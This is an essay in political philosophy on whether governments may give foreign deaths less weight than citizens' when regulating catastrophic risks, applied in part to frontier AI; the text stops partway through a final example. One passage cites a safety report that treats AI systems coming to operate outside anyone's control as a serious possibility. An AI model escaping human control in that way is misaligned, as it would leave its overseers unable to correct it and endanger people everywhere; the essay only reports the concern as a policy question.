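# Whether governments may discount foreign lives when regulating catastrophic technological risk

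## What it means for a state to discount foreign lives

A government discounts foreign lives when it gives a foreigner's death less weight than a citizen's in its decisions. Governments face this choice whenever they regulate an activity whose dangers cross borders, such as nuclear testing, laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, burning fossil fuels or, more recently, developing artificial intelligence.

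Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require safeguards for a new technology that companies in its country are developing. If the technology fails catastrophically, it will kill a million people, 50,000 of them citizens and 950,000 of them foreigners. The safeguards would cost the country $20 billion and lower the chance of that failure from 2 percent to 1 percent. In expectation (on average, over many such gambles), they would prevent the deaths of 500 citizens and 9,500 foreigners. Regulators commonly put a money value on preventing one expected death, called the value of a statistical life, and here it is $10 million.

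### The weight w

Whether the safeguards are worth their cost depends on how much a foreigner's life counts in the decision compared with a citizen's. If this weight, w, runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally), the benefit of the safeguards is $10 million × (500 + 9,500 × w), which the regulator compares with the $20 billion cost.

| Weight w | Prevented deaths, as counted | Benefit | Require the safeguards? |
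|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | $5 billion | No |
| 0.1 | 1,450 | $14.5 billion | No |
| 0.5 | 5,250 | $52.5 billion | Yes |
| 1 | 10,000 | $100 billion | Yes |

The decision changes at a w of about 0.16, so at this price a government can be far from impartial and still decide as an impartial one would. If the safeguards cost $60 billion, the decision would change at a w of about 0.58.

All three policies (w at 0, w at 1 and w in between) have counterparts in practice or in proposals. *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* (Dana, 2010) describes American cost-benefit analysis as traditionally "highly parochial". It has left out gains and losses to people who do not live in the United States, which amounts to a w of 0. The Biden administration came nearer to 1 by including harm to people who are not U.S. citizens when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide emissions. *Valuing Foreign Lives*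 (Rowell and Wexler, 2014) suggests that the best default is to spend domestic resources according to what people at home are willing to pay to protect foreigners. That would probably put w between 0 and 1, though the method doesn't guarantee it.

Citizens are not necessarily entitled to choose the weight, w, that they give to foreign lives. Derek Parfit's 1983 essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future* distinguishes whether a community may care less about some people from whether its government should override a majority that does. A commitment to democracy answers only the second question. Parfit remarks that if a majority wanted an aggressive war and cared nothing for the foreigners it would kill, this would not show that they were right not to care.

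A government can have reasons to protect foreigners more or less that do not change w. One that cares nothing for foreigners may still pay to protect them because their deaths would disrupt its trade or provoke retaliation. Its w is still 0, because it is counting only the harm to its own citizens. Similarly, a regulator may doubt that safeguards adopted at home would do much good abroad. That is a reason to enter fewer than 9,500 prevented deaths in the sum, but not to give each of those deaths less weight.

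### Nationality and time

In economics, discounting usually means treating a cost or benefit as worth less the later it arrives, at a fixed percentage per year. At 5 percent, Parfit notes, an effect next year counts more than a thousand times as much as the same effect in 200 years. This is separate from discounting foreign lives, because the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's citizenship. An agency could discount deaths in 2050 steeply and still count citizens and foreigners who die that year equally, or it could refuse to discount the future and ignore foreigners entirely.

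One estimate shows the two operations side by side. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, work out what it would be worth to the United States to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point over a decade. They count American lives only and get $1.27 trillion. Then, because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, they discount it at 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. The foreign deaths had dropped out before any discounting over time began, and a lower yearly rate would not put them back. (The two authors do think there is a case for counting them.)

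Proposals for reform can also fail to address the discounting of foreign lives. In *Valuing Future Lives*, Hemel and Masur (2026) find that American regulators substantially discount the prevention of deaths in the medium and long term, and they want agencies to presume that a life saved in the future has the same value as one saved today. An agency could adopt that presumption and still give foreign lives no weight (w = 0).

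Parfit thinks discounting for time is a mistake. Later effects are often less certain, or fall on richer people, but he thinks a government should adjust for those facts directly instead of using time as a proxy for them. He points out that most of our fellow citizens live closer to us than most foreigners do, yet nobody proposes discounting the effects of our acts by some percentage per yard. Discounting for nationality is harder to dismiss, because many people believe that a government has special obligations to its citizens that arise from their relation to it. If relations matter, remote generations might also count for less, since they are only distantly related to anyone alive. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers may have agreed so widely on not discounting for time as such because they neglected reasons based on such relations.

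### Weights and constraints

So far, foreign deaths have counted as one term in a sum, so a large enough term on the other side can always outweigh them. If the safeguards cost $150 billion, even a regulator with a w of 1 would reject them. A constraint, by contrast, rules out some acts whatever the sum comes to. A government might hold, for example, that it may not expose foreigners to more than a certain chance of death, however much its own citizens stand to gain.

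A government's choice of w is separate from whether it accepts a constraint. Suppose it sets w at 0 but accepts a constraint that permits a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and forbids a 2 percent risk. The safeguards will fail its cost-benefit test by $15 billion, but it will have to require them anyway. A government that sets w at 1 and accepts no constraint gives foreigners full weight, but it may still let some of them die when the gains to everyone else are big enough, just as it would with its own citizens.

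One of Parfit's examples falls close to this line. In it, the U.S. government decides to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and predicts that the fallout will kill several people. It could move the tests to the Indian Ocean, so that the dead would be foreigners. If w is below 1, moving the tests lowers the weighted death toll, which gives the government a reason to do it. Parfit finds it plausible that citizenship makes no moral difference here. He writes that perhaps the government should in general put its own citizens first, but that "this does not apply to the infliction of grave harms."

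Read strictly, that is still a claim about weights. It sets w at 1 for grave harms that a government inflicts, but it doesn't settle whether the tests may go ahead. Someone who believes that a government may not kill bystanders with fallout at all, whether in Nevada or in the Indian Ocean, is adding a constraint. Parfit also uses the case to appeal to intuition and gives no argument, so a reader who is willing to move the tests doesn't yet have a reason to reconsider.

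### Aiding and not harming

That example depends largely on the word "infliction", which rests on an old distinction between duties to aid and duties not to harm. A duty to aid, or positive duty, is a duty to protect or benefit people threatened by harm one did not cause. If a bystander ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, he has a duty to aid. A duty not to harm, or negative duty, is a duty to refrain from injuring people, and a man who pushes the child into the pond violates it.

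Lichtenberg observes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”* that nobody disputes that there are duties not to harm, whereas some philosophers doubt that duties to aid exist and others argue about how far they extend. Lichtenberg uses the example of a child drowning in a pond to show one sense in which harming is worse than failing to aid. A man who pushed the child in has every reason to rescue her that a bystander has, and the further reason that he put her there. The example does not show how much this further reason adds, and if the bystander's reason is already very strong, the two men's reasons may differ little in strength.

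Some philosophers deny that killing is in itself worse than letting die. James Rachels argued for this by imagining a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and another who means to do so but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels judged the two equally bad. Warren Quinn replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, that the distinction concerns justification. Killing someone takes much stronger reasons to justify than letting someone die, and that can be true even if the two are equally wicked when unjustified. On Quinn's view, the duty not to harm is stronger than an ordinary consideration to be weighed against others but weaker than an absolute constraint, because only very good reasons can defeat it.

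According to the same entry, a person can kill without making death certain. If a poisoner's doses had a 20 percent chance of failing and the victim dies, the poisoner has still killed the victim. So the fact that a catastrophe might never have happened does not turn a government's harm into a mere failure to aid.

Given this distinction, a single w may be too coarse. A government could give foreigners a w of 0.05 when setting its budget for fighting epidemics abroad and a w of 1 when deciding whether to release something lethal into the wind. Regulation resembles both cases, because private companies build the technology and the government only permits it. Safeguards are a form of aid to foreigners if the government is like the bystander, but part of not killing them if it is like the man who pushed. Lichtenberg notes that harm is traditionally pictured as involving one agent whose act is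 enough by itself to injure a victim close by. That picture poorly fits a technology that several firms develop with a government's permission and that kills people years later on another continent.

### Three positions on what states owe outsiders

Political philosophers have argued about foreigners mostly when discussing wealth and poverty, and three positions from that debate recur in discussions of risk.

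Cosmopolitanism is the view that every person deserves equal moral concern, whatever their citizenship. Many of the cosmopolitans discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) want to take the principles of economic justice that philosophers had worked out for a single society and apply them to the whole world.

Statism is the view that some demanding duties of justice hold only among people who share a state. *Four liberal-egalitarian models of global justice* (Culp 2013) describes liberal statists who accept that all human beings have equal moral worth and hold that justice across borders requires only that everyone have enough.

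Political realism is the view that national interest should guide what states do. Its strong form adds that states owe outsiders no moral consideration.

Strong realism sets w at 0, and cosmopolitanism points towards 1. Statism does not determine w, because it is a theory about who must share wealth and opportunity with whom. A person can believe that Norwegians owe Bolivians no share of their oil money without believing that a Bolivian's death counts for less than a Norwegian's.

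### Why frontier AI raises the question

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, comes from very few places. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, published in late November, Gul (2026) calls the frontier "largely a contest among just three companies", Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of them American. The work is spread more widely in China, where Gul counts dozens of firms with competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and the food-delivery company Meituan. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to The Next Web's (2026) coverage of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The index also shows that large-scale computing power is concentrated in a small number of countries, even as more governments try to build their own AI capacity. In *America, China,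 and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that people elsewhere have little say in how companies build and test the technology or in how governments control it.

The United States has about 330 million of the world's little over 8 billion people. If an AI catastrophe were equally likely to kill anyone anywhere, about 96 of every 100 people killed would be foreigners to the American government, and about 83 of every 100 would be foreigners to the Chinese government. The regulator example at the start of this section, with 95 foreign deaths in every 100, is close to the American case.

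The likelihood of such a catastrophe is disputed. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026), and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each named a member of its advisory panel. The report takes seriously the possibility that AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it also cautions that experts differ widely on how probable this is. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparably permanent, at 5 percent. The survey predates today's systems, and Shulman and Thornley warn that small changes in wording shifted researchers' answers in an earlier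 survey. The 2022 answers are therefore better evidence that informed people take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

Governments have begun to act on the dangers of AI. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a July 2026 commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four fears that recur in the major powers' policies: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme, centred on cybersecurity, under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing.

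## The cosmopolitan case for counting everyone equally

Cosmopolitans think a government needs a justification before it counts a foreigner's death for less than a citizen's. Their argument is short:

1. Every person has equal moral worth.
2. People do not choose the nationality they are born with, and it does not change what their lives are worth.
3. A government that gives a foreign death less weight (a w below 1) therefore needs a justification for doing so.

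Few political philosophers reject the first premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* describes as the starting point of liberal political philosophy. But cosmopolitans interpret it in a fairly demanding way. Pogge's *Cosmopolitanism* identifies four commitments they share: individual people, rather than nations or states, are what ultimately matter; each person counts in the same way as any other; everyone is included; and these principles bind every agent, including governments. Without the last commitment, someone could accept that a Bolivian's life is worth as much as a Norwegian's but hold that only Bolivia is responsible for protecting it. For Pogge's cosmopolitan, each person is a concern for everyone, not only for compatriots.

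Caney (2009), in *Cosmopolitanism and Justice*, defends the second premise in two ways, though he is writing about opportunities and wealth rather than deaths. The first is that people should not have worse prospects because of things they are not responsible for, such as the class or ethnic group they were born into, and nationality is usually another such thing. David Miller objects that unchosen features often do justify different treatment. Nobody chooses a congenital disability, yet almost everyone thinks disabled people should get extra resources. Caney replies, as does Knight (2011) in *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism*, that the complaint was about disadvantage, not different treatment. Extra resources for disabled people reduce a disadvantage they did not choose, whereas a low w adds to one.

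Caney's other defence is that nationality doesn't give one person a stronger claim than another. Need, hard work or having cleaned the sewers might strengthen someone's claim, but being Swedish does not. This defence applies to deaths better than the first does. A woman who moves to Sweden and becomes a citizen has chosen her nationality, and nobody thinks her death matters more or less than a native Swede's because of that choice.

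Neither defence shows that w must be 1. Both support the claim that a person's nationality does not make her death less bad, but believers in special obligations can agree with that. A father who saves his own daughter first need not think that other children are worth less, because his reason is his relation to her. The defences therefore show that a government needs a justification for discounting foreign lives, which it might be able to give.

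Cosmopolitans also disagree about why foreigners have claims of justice. As Caney recounts, Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that trade and international institutions had tied countries into a single scheme, so principles of economic justice had to cover everyone in it. Caney thinks being human is enough. He imagines poor islanders across a dangerous strait. We do not trade with them or affect them, but we could help them without unreasonable sacrifice, and he thinks justice would require us to do so. The dispute matters less for a global hazard, because it would endanger the islanders whether or not they traded with anyone.

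### Singer on distance and partiality

Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* uses the example of a child drowning in a pond to argue that it makes no moral difference whether the person I can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away. In *Outsiders*, a later defence of that view, Singer accepts that distance can make it less certain that help will arrive. That uncertainty changes how many deaths a government can expect to prevent, but not how much weight it should give each death.

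According to Singer, nobody has disputed the point about distance itself. His critics say that we have special obligations to family, friends and fellow citizens. Singer responds with Henry Sidgwick's description of the common morality of Victorian England, which lists those to whom people thought they owed special kindness: parents, children, friends, neighbours, fellow countrymen, and perhaps members of their own race. If the strength of people's intuitions did not justify favouring their own race, it cannot justify favouring compatriots either. Singer proposes that we accept a special duty only if we can defend having it from an impartial point of view.

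Partiality towards one's own children passes this test. Some early Israeli kibbutzim, which were socialist collectives, raised children communally and frowned on parents who showed their own child particular affection. Mothers still crept into the nursery at night to kiss their sleeping children. Singer concludes that suppressing such love would have serious drawbacks and leave the children worse off. Racial partiality fails the test, since it has done enormous harm and societies have shown that they can reduce it. Partiality towards compatriots is harder to judge. Whether it passes depends largely on how it affects people in general.

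### Weak and strong cosmopolitanism

Knight, following Miller, distinguishes two views called cosmopolitanism. Weak cosmopolitanism requires equal concern for everyone, so every person's claims count when a government decides what to do. Strong cosmopolitanism adds that everyone is owed equal treatment in some substantial sense.

Weak cosmopolitanism requires w to be above 0, but not by any particular amount, and many statists accept it. Even on this view, Knight notes, a country may not dump its nuclear waste on foreign soil with no regard for the people there. Strong cosmopolitanism, applied to deaths, supports a w of 1. In the regulator example, a weak cosmopolitan could consider the foreigners, settle on a w of 0.1 and reject the safeguards, while a strong cosmopolitan would have to require them.

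A person can set w at 1 for deaths without being a strong cosmopolitan about other things. Under Knight's version of strong cosmopolitanism, nobody should be worse off than others because of things they are not responsible for, which would require redistributing wealth on a vast scale. Counting deaths equally in a safety rule commits a government to much less.

Pogge takes a position between the two. He calls it a "non-starter" to require people or states to be impartial in everything they do, and he allows a state to show special concern for its members. He requires full impartiality only for certain duties, including the duty not to violate human rights. For example, a driver may not take greater drink-driving risks abroad on the ground that the people he endangers are only foreigners. On this view, w can be low when a government decides whom to help but must be 1 when it would otherwise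 violate someone's rights.

Ordinary moral thinking seems to follow a similar pattern. Barry, in *Local Priorities, Universal Priorities, and Enabling Harm*, observes that it gives outsiders' interests no fixed weight relative to those of locals. Most people would let a rich country spend money making a stretch of road slightly safer, even if the same money could save hundreds of lives abroad. They would not let it put toxic waste in another country's water supply, even to prevent much larger health problems at home. Steinhoff, in *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'*, argues that Pogge's cosmopolitanism, which limits impartiality to social institutions, fails for much the same reasons as the unrestricted kind.

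### Goodin's assigned responsibility model

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin (1988) offers an impartial justification for putting compatriots first. He assumes that everyone has duties to everyone and asks how people could best carry them out.

Suppose a swimmer is drowning and hundreds of people are watching from the beach. If they all rush in, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. It is better to appoint a lifeguard. Her special duty to rescue swimmers is simply the general duty to save them, which the others have assigned to her. Similarly, a hospital gives each patient a particular doctor instead of having every doctor spend a little of the day on every patient.

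Goodin thinks national boundaries work the same way. Citizenship assigns each person a state to protect them. Officials' duties to their own citizens are, at root, "the general duties that everyone has toward everyone else worldwide."

Schooling shows why this permits partiality. The education ministries of Norway and Bolivia each know where their own pupils live and what language they speak. If each ministry divided its attention among all the world's children, most children would get a worse education. Similarly, two police forces with equal authority over one city would obstruct each other, like the swimmers on the beach. So Norway may plan its schools as if w were 0, and a cosmopolitan need not object, because every child still counts equally in the reasons for dividing the work this way.

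Goodin says states may press the claims of their own citizens only on the presumption that everyone has a protector. If a clerical error leaves a patient without a doctor, all the hospital's doctors become responsible for him. In the same way, all states together become responsible for a refugee whose own state will not or cannot protect her.

Protectors also need enough resources to do the job, and critics have pressed this point hardest. Singer points out that $1,000 is three times the average annual income in some countries but would barely keep a family for a month in a rich one. Knight reports that Miller thought it "grossly irrational", from a universal standpoint, to make Swedes, who have an annual income of $24,000 each, responsible for needy Swedes, and Somalis, who have $120, responsible for needy Somalis. Goodin largely accepts this criticism. He wants resources reallocated and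 concludes that in the present world it is often wrong to give compatriots priority, so his model justifies much less partiality than governments practise.

### A hazard that only one state can control

Goodin does not discuss technological catastrophes, but his model can be tested on one. Before introducing the lifeguard, he considers a simpler case in which only you can save a drowning person. The general duty to rescue falls on you, without anyone having to appoint you, because no one else can save them.

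Suppose that companies in one country are developing a technology that could kill people everywhere, and that only this source state can inspect their laboratories, require safeguards or shut them down. Bolivia's government may serve Bolivians well in other ways, but it can't protect them from this danger, so in this respect they are like the patient without a doctor. Responsibility for them would ordinarily fall on all states together, without requiring any particular state to act, but here it falls on the source state because no other state can act.

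This case is very different from schooling. When Norway leaves Bolivian children out of its plans, Bolivia includes them in its own. But if the regulator's country leaves out the 9,500 foreigners whom the safeguards would save, no government with the power to require the safeguards will count them. The usual excuse for partiality, that other governments are looking after their own people, is false here. The argument holds even if the source state is only a bystander to what its companies do, and it does not depend on Goodin's further claim that states must in some respects treat foreigners more carefully than citizens.

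A source state is seldom the only one that can act. Other governments can bargain with it, threaten sanctions or prepare for the damage, for example by stockpiling medicines. If they can protect their people well at a modest cost, some of the responsibility shifts back to them. Frontier AI has at least two source states, the United States and China, and neither can remove the whole danger alone. Each can still regulate the developers in its own territory, and under the model, it would be responsible for the risks that such regulation could reduce.

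In the regulator example, the safeguards cost the source state four times what they are worth to its own citizens. Since everyone shares the duty to protect people, and Goodin wants protectors to have the resources they need, the source state has a good case for asking other countries to help pay for them. It is less clear that the source state could refuse to act if those countries declined, since they would still be unable to require the safeguards themselves.

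### Objections and replies

Many critics think that defending partiality on impartial grounds misses the value of belonging to a community. The philosopher Bernard Williams complained that someone who needs an impartial reason to help a friend or spouse has "one thought too many". Peter Singer replies that people should have this extra thought when they reflect on their principles, not while they are visiting a friend in hospital. That answer suits governments fairly well, because an agency drafting a safety rule has time to reflect.

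Pogge adds that owing more to some people need not mean owing less to others. I may give money to one beggar and not another for no reason. If I become friends with Jane, I may have to help her before a stranger, but the stranger has lost nothing I owed him. Pogge concedes that this reply may be too strong, and it clearly fails wherever I already owed the two of them equal consideration. It does show that citizens could have a special claim to pensions and health care without foreigners losing any claim to protection from a hazard. Anyone who thinks that shared membership weakens that claim to protection needs a further argument, which statists have tried to supply. Knight accuses Miller of assuming that there are fundamental duties to compatriots without showing it. But Knight dismisses some of those duties as implausible "from a cosmopolitan perspective", so that part of the dispute is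 close to a stand-off.

Cosmopolitanism may also ask too much. If a rich country gave foreigners a w of 1 in its whole budget, it would probably have to send much of its welfare spending abroad. The clergyman Samuel Parr objected similarly to the philosopher William Godwin in 1800, arguing that people's strongest passions are for those close to them. Singer answers that people can be obliged to do what they are able to do, even if they are unlikely to do it. He accepts that he was wrong to spend money on home care for his mother, who had dementia, if it could clearly have done more good elsewhere. This answer may defend the principle, but it is little help to a minister who has to win an election.

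Safety rules usually require less than that. In a country of 330 million people, the $20 billion of safeguards comes to about $60 per person. But a w of 1 would justify spending up to $100 billion on the same safeguards, or about $300 per person, and giving up a valuable technology altogether could cost far more.

A last objection is that a government should act for its own citizens rather than for humanity. They fund it and, in a democracy, elect it, so it should represent them as a lawyer represents a client. John Rawls wrote that no people organised by its government is prepared to count benefits to another people as outweighing hardships to itself. Singer replies that this describes what governments accept now, which doesn't settle what they would accept if they were choosing impartially.

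Beitz's view of states would undercut the objection more directly. *Beyond Cosmopolitanism* attributes to him the thesis that a state's moral standing must reduce to the rights and duties of its individual members. If that is right, a government cannot be permitted to disregard foreigners when none of its citizens is. The paper objects that cosmopolitans rarely argue for this thesis, and that it does not obviously follow from caring about individuals.

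Goodin replies by accepting the comparison between governments and lawyers. He says a lawyer may press a client's case as hard as she can, but only if everyone else has a lawyer too. Foreigners facing a hazard that their own governments cannot control have no such advocate.

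## Why statists give compatriots priority

Statists usually accept that a Bolivian's life is worth as much as a Norwegian's, but they deny that this entitles the two to equal treatment from the Norwegian government. Niño Arnaiz (2025), in *Global Justice and Open Borders*, explains that for statists moral equality has different implications in different institutional settings. On this view, sharing a state gives people special obligations to each other, and they owe less to everyone else.

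Statists disagree about which relation justifies giving compatriots priority. This matters for catastrophic risk because a relation that entitles citizens to better schools may not affect whose deaths a government should prevent.

### Lowering one claim or raising another

The weight w is a ratio, so a government can lower it either by counting a foreigner's death for less or by counting a citizen's death for more.

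Two governments with a w of 0.1 can disagree about whether to require the $20 billion of safeguards that would prevent 500 deaths at home and 9,500 abroad. One counts a citizen's life at the usual $10 million and a foreigner's at $1 million, so it puts the benefit at $14.5 billion and rejects the safeguards. The other counts a foreigner's life at the full $10 million but a citizen's at $100 million, because of its special obligations, so it puts the benefit at $145 billion and requires them.

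The second government would also reject the safeguards if its special obligations covered everything its citizens care about, including the taxes they would pay. It would then have to multiply the $20 billion by ten as well, and $200 billion is more than $145 billion. So whether a special obligation takes anything away from foreigners depends on which of the citizens' interests it covers.

### Shared coercion

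Michael Blake argued in 2001 that people may demand equality from a state because it forces everyone in its territory to obey its laws. Ronzoni and Valentini set out his reasoning in *Global Justice and the Role of the State*. Coercion threatens people's autonomy, their ability to run their own lives, because it subjects them to someone else's will. But people also need a state to live autonomously, since it takes coercion to provide the rule of law, basic health care and education. The state must therefore justify its coercion to everyone under it, including the worst off. Blake thinks it can do this only by giving everyone equal control over the laws and equal access to basic freedoms and economic goods.

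Foreigners do not live under the state's coercive laws, so they cannot demand equality on that ground. But Blake thinks that everyone, simply as a person, has a claim to enough to lead an autonomous life, though not to as much as others have. Staying alive is surely part of having enough. Coercion therefore explains why Norwegians may object to large inequalities among themselves, but it gives Norway no reason to count a Bolivian's death for less than a Norwegian's.

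Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that citizens have standing to object to arbitrary inequalities because they are subject to their state's laws and, since the state acts in their name, also joint authors of them. A state does not ask foreigners to accept its laws. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), Nagel says the state need only tell them that its policies "do not violate their prepolitical human rights", meaning rights that people have whether or not they share a state. Cohen and Sabel's *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006) summarises his thesis as the claim that there is no justice outside the state. But Nagel considers justice only one part of morality, and he accepts a humanitarian duty to assist foreigners.

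It is not obvious why making the laws should give people a claim to equality. Participants in the Pomona class noticed that people under a dictator have little part in making the laws, so Nagel's argument seems to give them a weaker claim to equality than citizens of a democracy have. Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, tries to explain the connection. On his reconstruction, an inequality is unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. Citizens are collectively responsible for the inequalities that result from laws made in their name, whereas no such collective agent is responsible for the gap between Norwegian and Bolivian incomes. Miklosi rejects even this improved argument because he thinks Nagel's own link between authority and justice should lead Nagel to apply standards of justice to the whole system of states.

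States also coerce foreigners, most obviously at the border, so critics ask why foreigners cannot demand equality too. Niño Arnaiz answers that citizens need their own state's coercion to live autonomously, while foreigners have another state to provide this. On this view, a state that coerces foreigners owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, but not equal shares.

Niño Arnaiz concludes from this that a state may keep immigrants out only when admitting them would undermine the institutions on which justice at home depends. A small gain in equality among citizens is not enough, which few statists would welcome. Niño Arnaiz assumes a strict separation between citizens and foreigners for the sake of argument, but considers it untenable in the real world and finds it more sensible for duties of distributive justice to grow as people's lives become more entangled.

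Another objection is that coercion may not require equality even among compatriots. In *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, Klosko (2009) complains that Blake's argument uses distributive justice "almost as a bribe" to win the consent of the poor. He argues that the poor already have a good reason to accept the state's coercion, because they could not lead autonomous lives without it.

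### Reciprocity

In 2007, Andrea Sangiovanni imagined a state that temporarily loses its power to enforce the law. He thought its citizens would still have egalitarian obligations to each other, so coercion could not be the source of those obligations. He thought the obligations came from what citizens produce together, such as security and a reliable legal system. In his view, if some people benefited from this joint effort while others only bore its burdens, the first group would be exploiting the second.

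One could reply that coercion is one of several grounds of justice, as *A Brief for Pluralism* suggests in defending cosmopolitan versions of the coercion account. But a statist who accepts this can no longer conclude that foreigners have no claim just because the state doesn't coerce them.

Klosko tries to show how joint production leads to redistribution:

1. Nobody can live an acceptable life without certain public goods, including law and order, defence and basic public health.
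2. Supplying these goods requires most people to obey the law and pay taxes, so the state compels them to.
3. People can reasonably disagree about how to supply them, for example about whether to have a volunteer army or a draft. Everyone who has to contribute should therefore have an equal say.
4. An equal say is worth little to someone who works sixteen hours a day or has had no schooling. The state must therefore guarantee its citizens an education and an adequate income.

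On this argument, a state has a duty to favour compatriots when it redistributes wealth. They gain political influence, along with the schooling and income they need to exercise it. None of the four steps concerns the value of a foreigner's life. Klosko says a complete account would also weigh these duties against duties to the global poor, but he does not attempt this.

An obvious objection to statism is that people also cooperate across borders. Ronzoni and Valentini point to the European Court of Human Rights, the European Union's competition law and the euro, which all help provide things Blake and Sangiovanni think people need for autonomy. Ronzoni and Valentini infer that Greeks are entitled to an equal share of the benefits and burdens of the common currency and to equal control over it, though not to German living standards. Klosko replies that international schemes are mostly voluntary,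 that their benefits are mainly economic and that individuals take part in them only through their states. Sangiovanni has since worked out an intermediate set of duties among members of the European Union.

Klosko concedes that global warming, and perhaps disease, nuclear proliferation or terrorism, could change this. If people everywhere had to cooperate to contain such a threat, they might owe each other redistribution across borders. A technology that could kill people in every country might be a threat of this kind, but only if containing it took cooperation from people in general. If one state could contain it without foreigners' help, they would gain no new claim from reciprocity, though they would keep whatever claims they have as human beings.

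Some citizens can't contribute either. A severely disabled man may never pay taxes or serve in the army, yet nobody thinks his government may leave him in a burning building. Klosko replies that his principle excludes few people and that some other moral principle may give those people similar rights. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens any attempt to use reciprocity to justify giving foreigners lower priority. If a man who contributes nothing has a full claim to rescue, that claim must rest on something other than reciprocity, and foreigners may have a claim on the same basis.

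### National community

Nationalists trace special obligations to a shared culture and history. In *Justice for Earthlings*, Miller (2013) argues that principles of justice are always rooted in particular social contexts, and that national boundaries make global justice different from justice within a society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nationalists like Miller are committed to the fairly modest conclusion that nationality has some moral relevance and that the principles for sharing wealth within a nation may not be right for the whole world. Someone can accept all of these claims and still count foreign and domestic deaths equally.

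Alasdair MacIntyre makes a much stronger claim, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on international justice. He argues that people learn morality only as the rules of a particular community, that the community's shared understandings give them their reasons to follow those rules, and that hardly anyone could keep behaving well without its support. He concludes that loyalty to the community is a precondition of morality, and that when nations compete for scarce resources, a patriot must advance his own nation's interests even if impartial reasoning would favour the other side. Michael Walzer similarly defends a community's right to close its borders to people who are needier than anyone inside. MacIntyre's argument comes closer than any other in this debate to permitting a low w, because the loyalty it requires can extend to almost anything the nation wants.

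But even if people can learn morality only in a community, what they learn there may apply to outsiders, just as arithmetic learned from one teacher in one language also applies in other countries.

The encyclopedia objects that MacIntyre and Walzer rely on an unclear idea of national survival. If they mean that the nation's members would literally die, those members have a powerful claim, but so does anyone whose life is in danger, and no theory of nationhood is needed to explain that claim. If they mean that the nation's present customs must survive, the trouble is that customs change all the time anyway. A nationalist can answer that the members should at least control those changes themselves. That answer helps justify national control of schools or immigration, but a safety rule that costs each citizen $60 would hardly threaten the members' control over how their customs change.

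### Membership valued for its own sake

Samuel Scheffler bases special responsibilities on the reasons people have to value a relationship for its own sake, rather than on what citizens do for each other. He argues that valuing a friendship this way partly means seeing a friend's needs as reasons to act in ways that a stranger's needs are not. If people have good reason to value belonging to a political community this way, they have special responsibilities to its other members. As in Pogge's example of befriending Jane, outsiders lose nothing they were already owed.

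Scheffler also described a serious problem for this view, which he called the distributive objection. Citizens of a rich country already benefit from belonging to it. If membership also entitles them to each other's help first, outsiders miss those benefits and their claims also come second to those of the people who have them. Scheffler doesn't think the objection shows that special responsibilities are an illusion, because people can't value their relationships without recognising some. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to abolish special responsibilities, but it doesn't settle how much a rich country may do for its own members while outsiders are in danger.

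### Shared risk

Richard Vernon thinks special obligations to compatriots come from the dangers of living under a state. *States of Risk* (2007) introduced this account, and Vernon developed it in *Cosmopolitan Regard*. Citizens who maintain a state expose each other to risks they would not otherwise face. Officials may persecute innocent people, voters may choose a disastrous policy, and cars will kill some people on public roads. Everyone who helps maintain the state is complicit in these risks, so citizens owe each other protection against them.

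Vernon adds the condition that a group may give its members special advantages only if outsiders are free to do the same for themselves. When other people's states fail to protect them, or attack them, citizens of working states have a duty to help. Jones (2011), in *Cosmopolitan Regard, Motivation, and Multiple Jurisdictions*, emphasises Vernon's claim that obligations to citizens and to outsiders rest "on the same footing". Vernon's account makes priority for compatriots depend more directly on how outsiders are faring than any other statist account does.

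Reviewing the book, Miller (2011) objects that a legitimate state removes more danger than it creates, so people gain overall by joining one. "If everyone benefits, who owes what to whom?" he asks. He also finds it paradoxical that Britain's legitimacy depends on whether it intervenes in Somalia. Jones explains that Vernon accepts that the risks of having a state are worth taking but holds that citizens are still complicit in them. This reply to the first objection seems right. Miners, for example, may all gain from working a pit together and still owe a special effort to any of them whom it traps. Miller's worry about Somalia is harder to answer, since the more help Vernon's condition requires, the fewer states will meet it.

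### A hundred citizens or a thousand foreigners

Suppose a state has money for only one rescue. It can save 100 of its citizens from a flood, or 1,000 foreigners from a flood in a country whose government cannot reach them. Neither the victims nor the state caused the floods.

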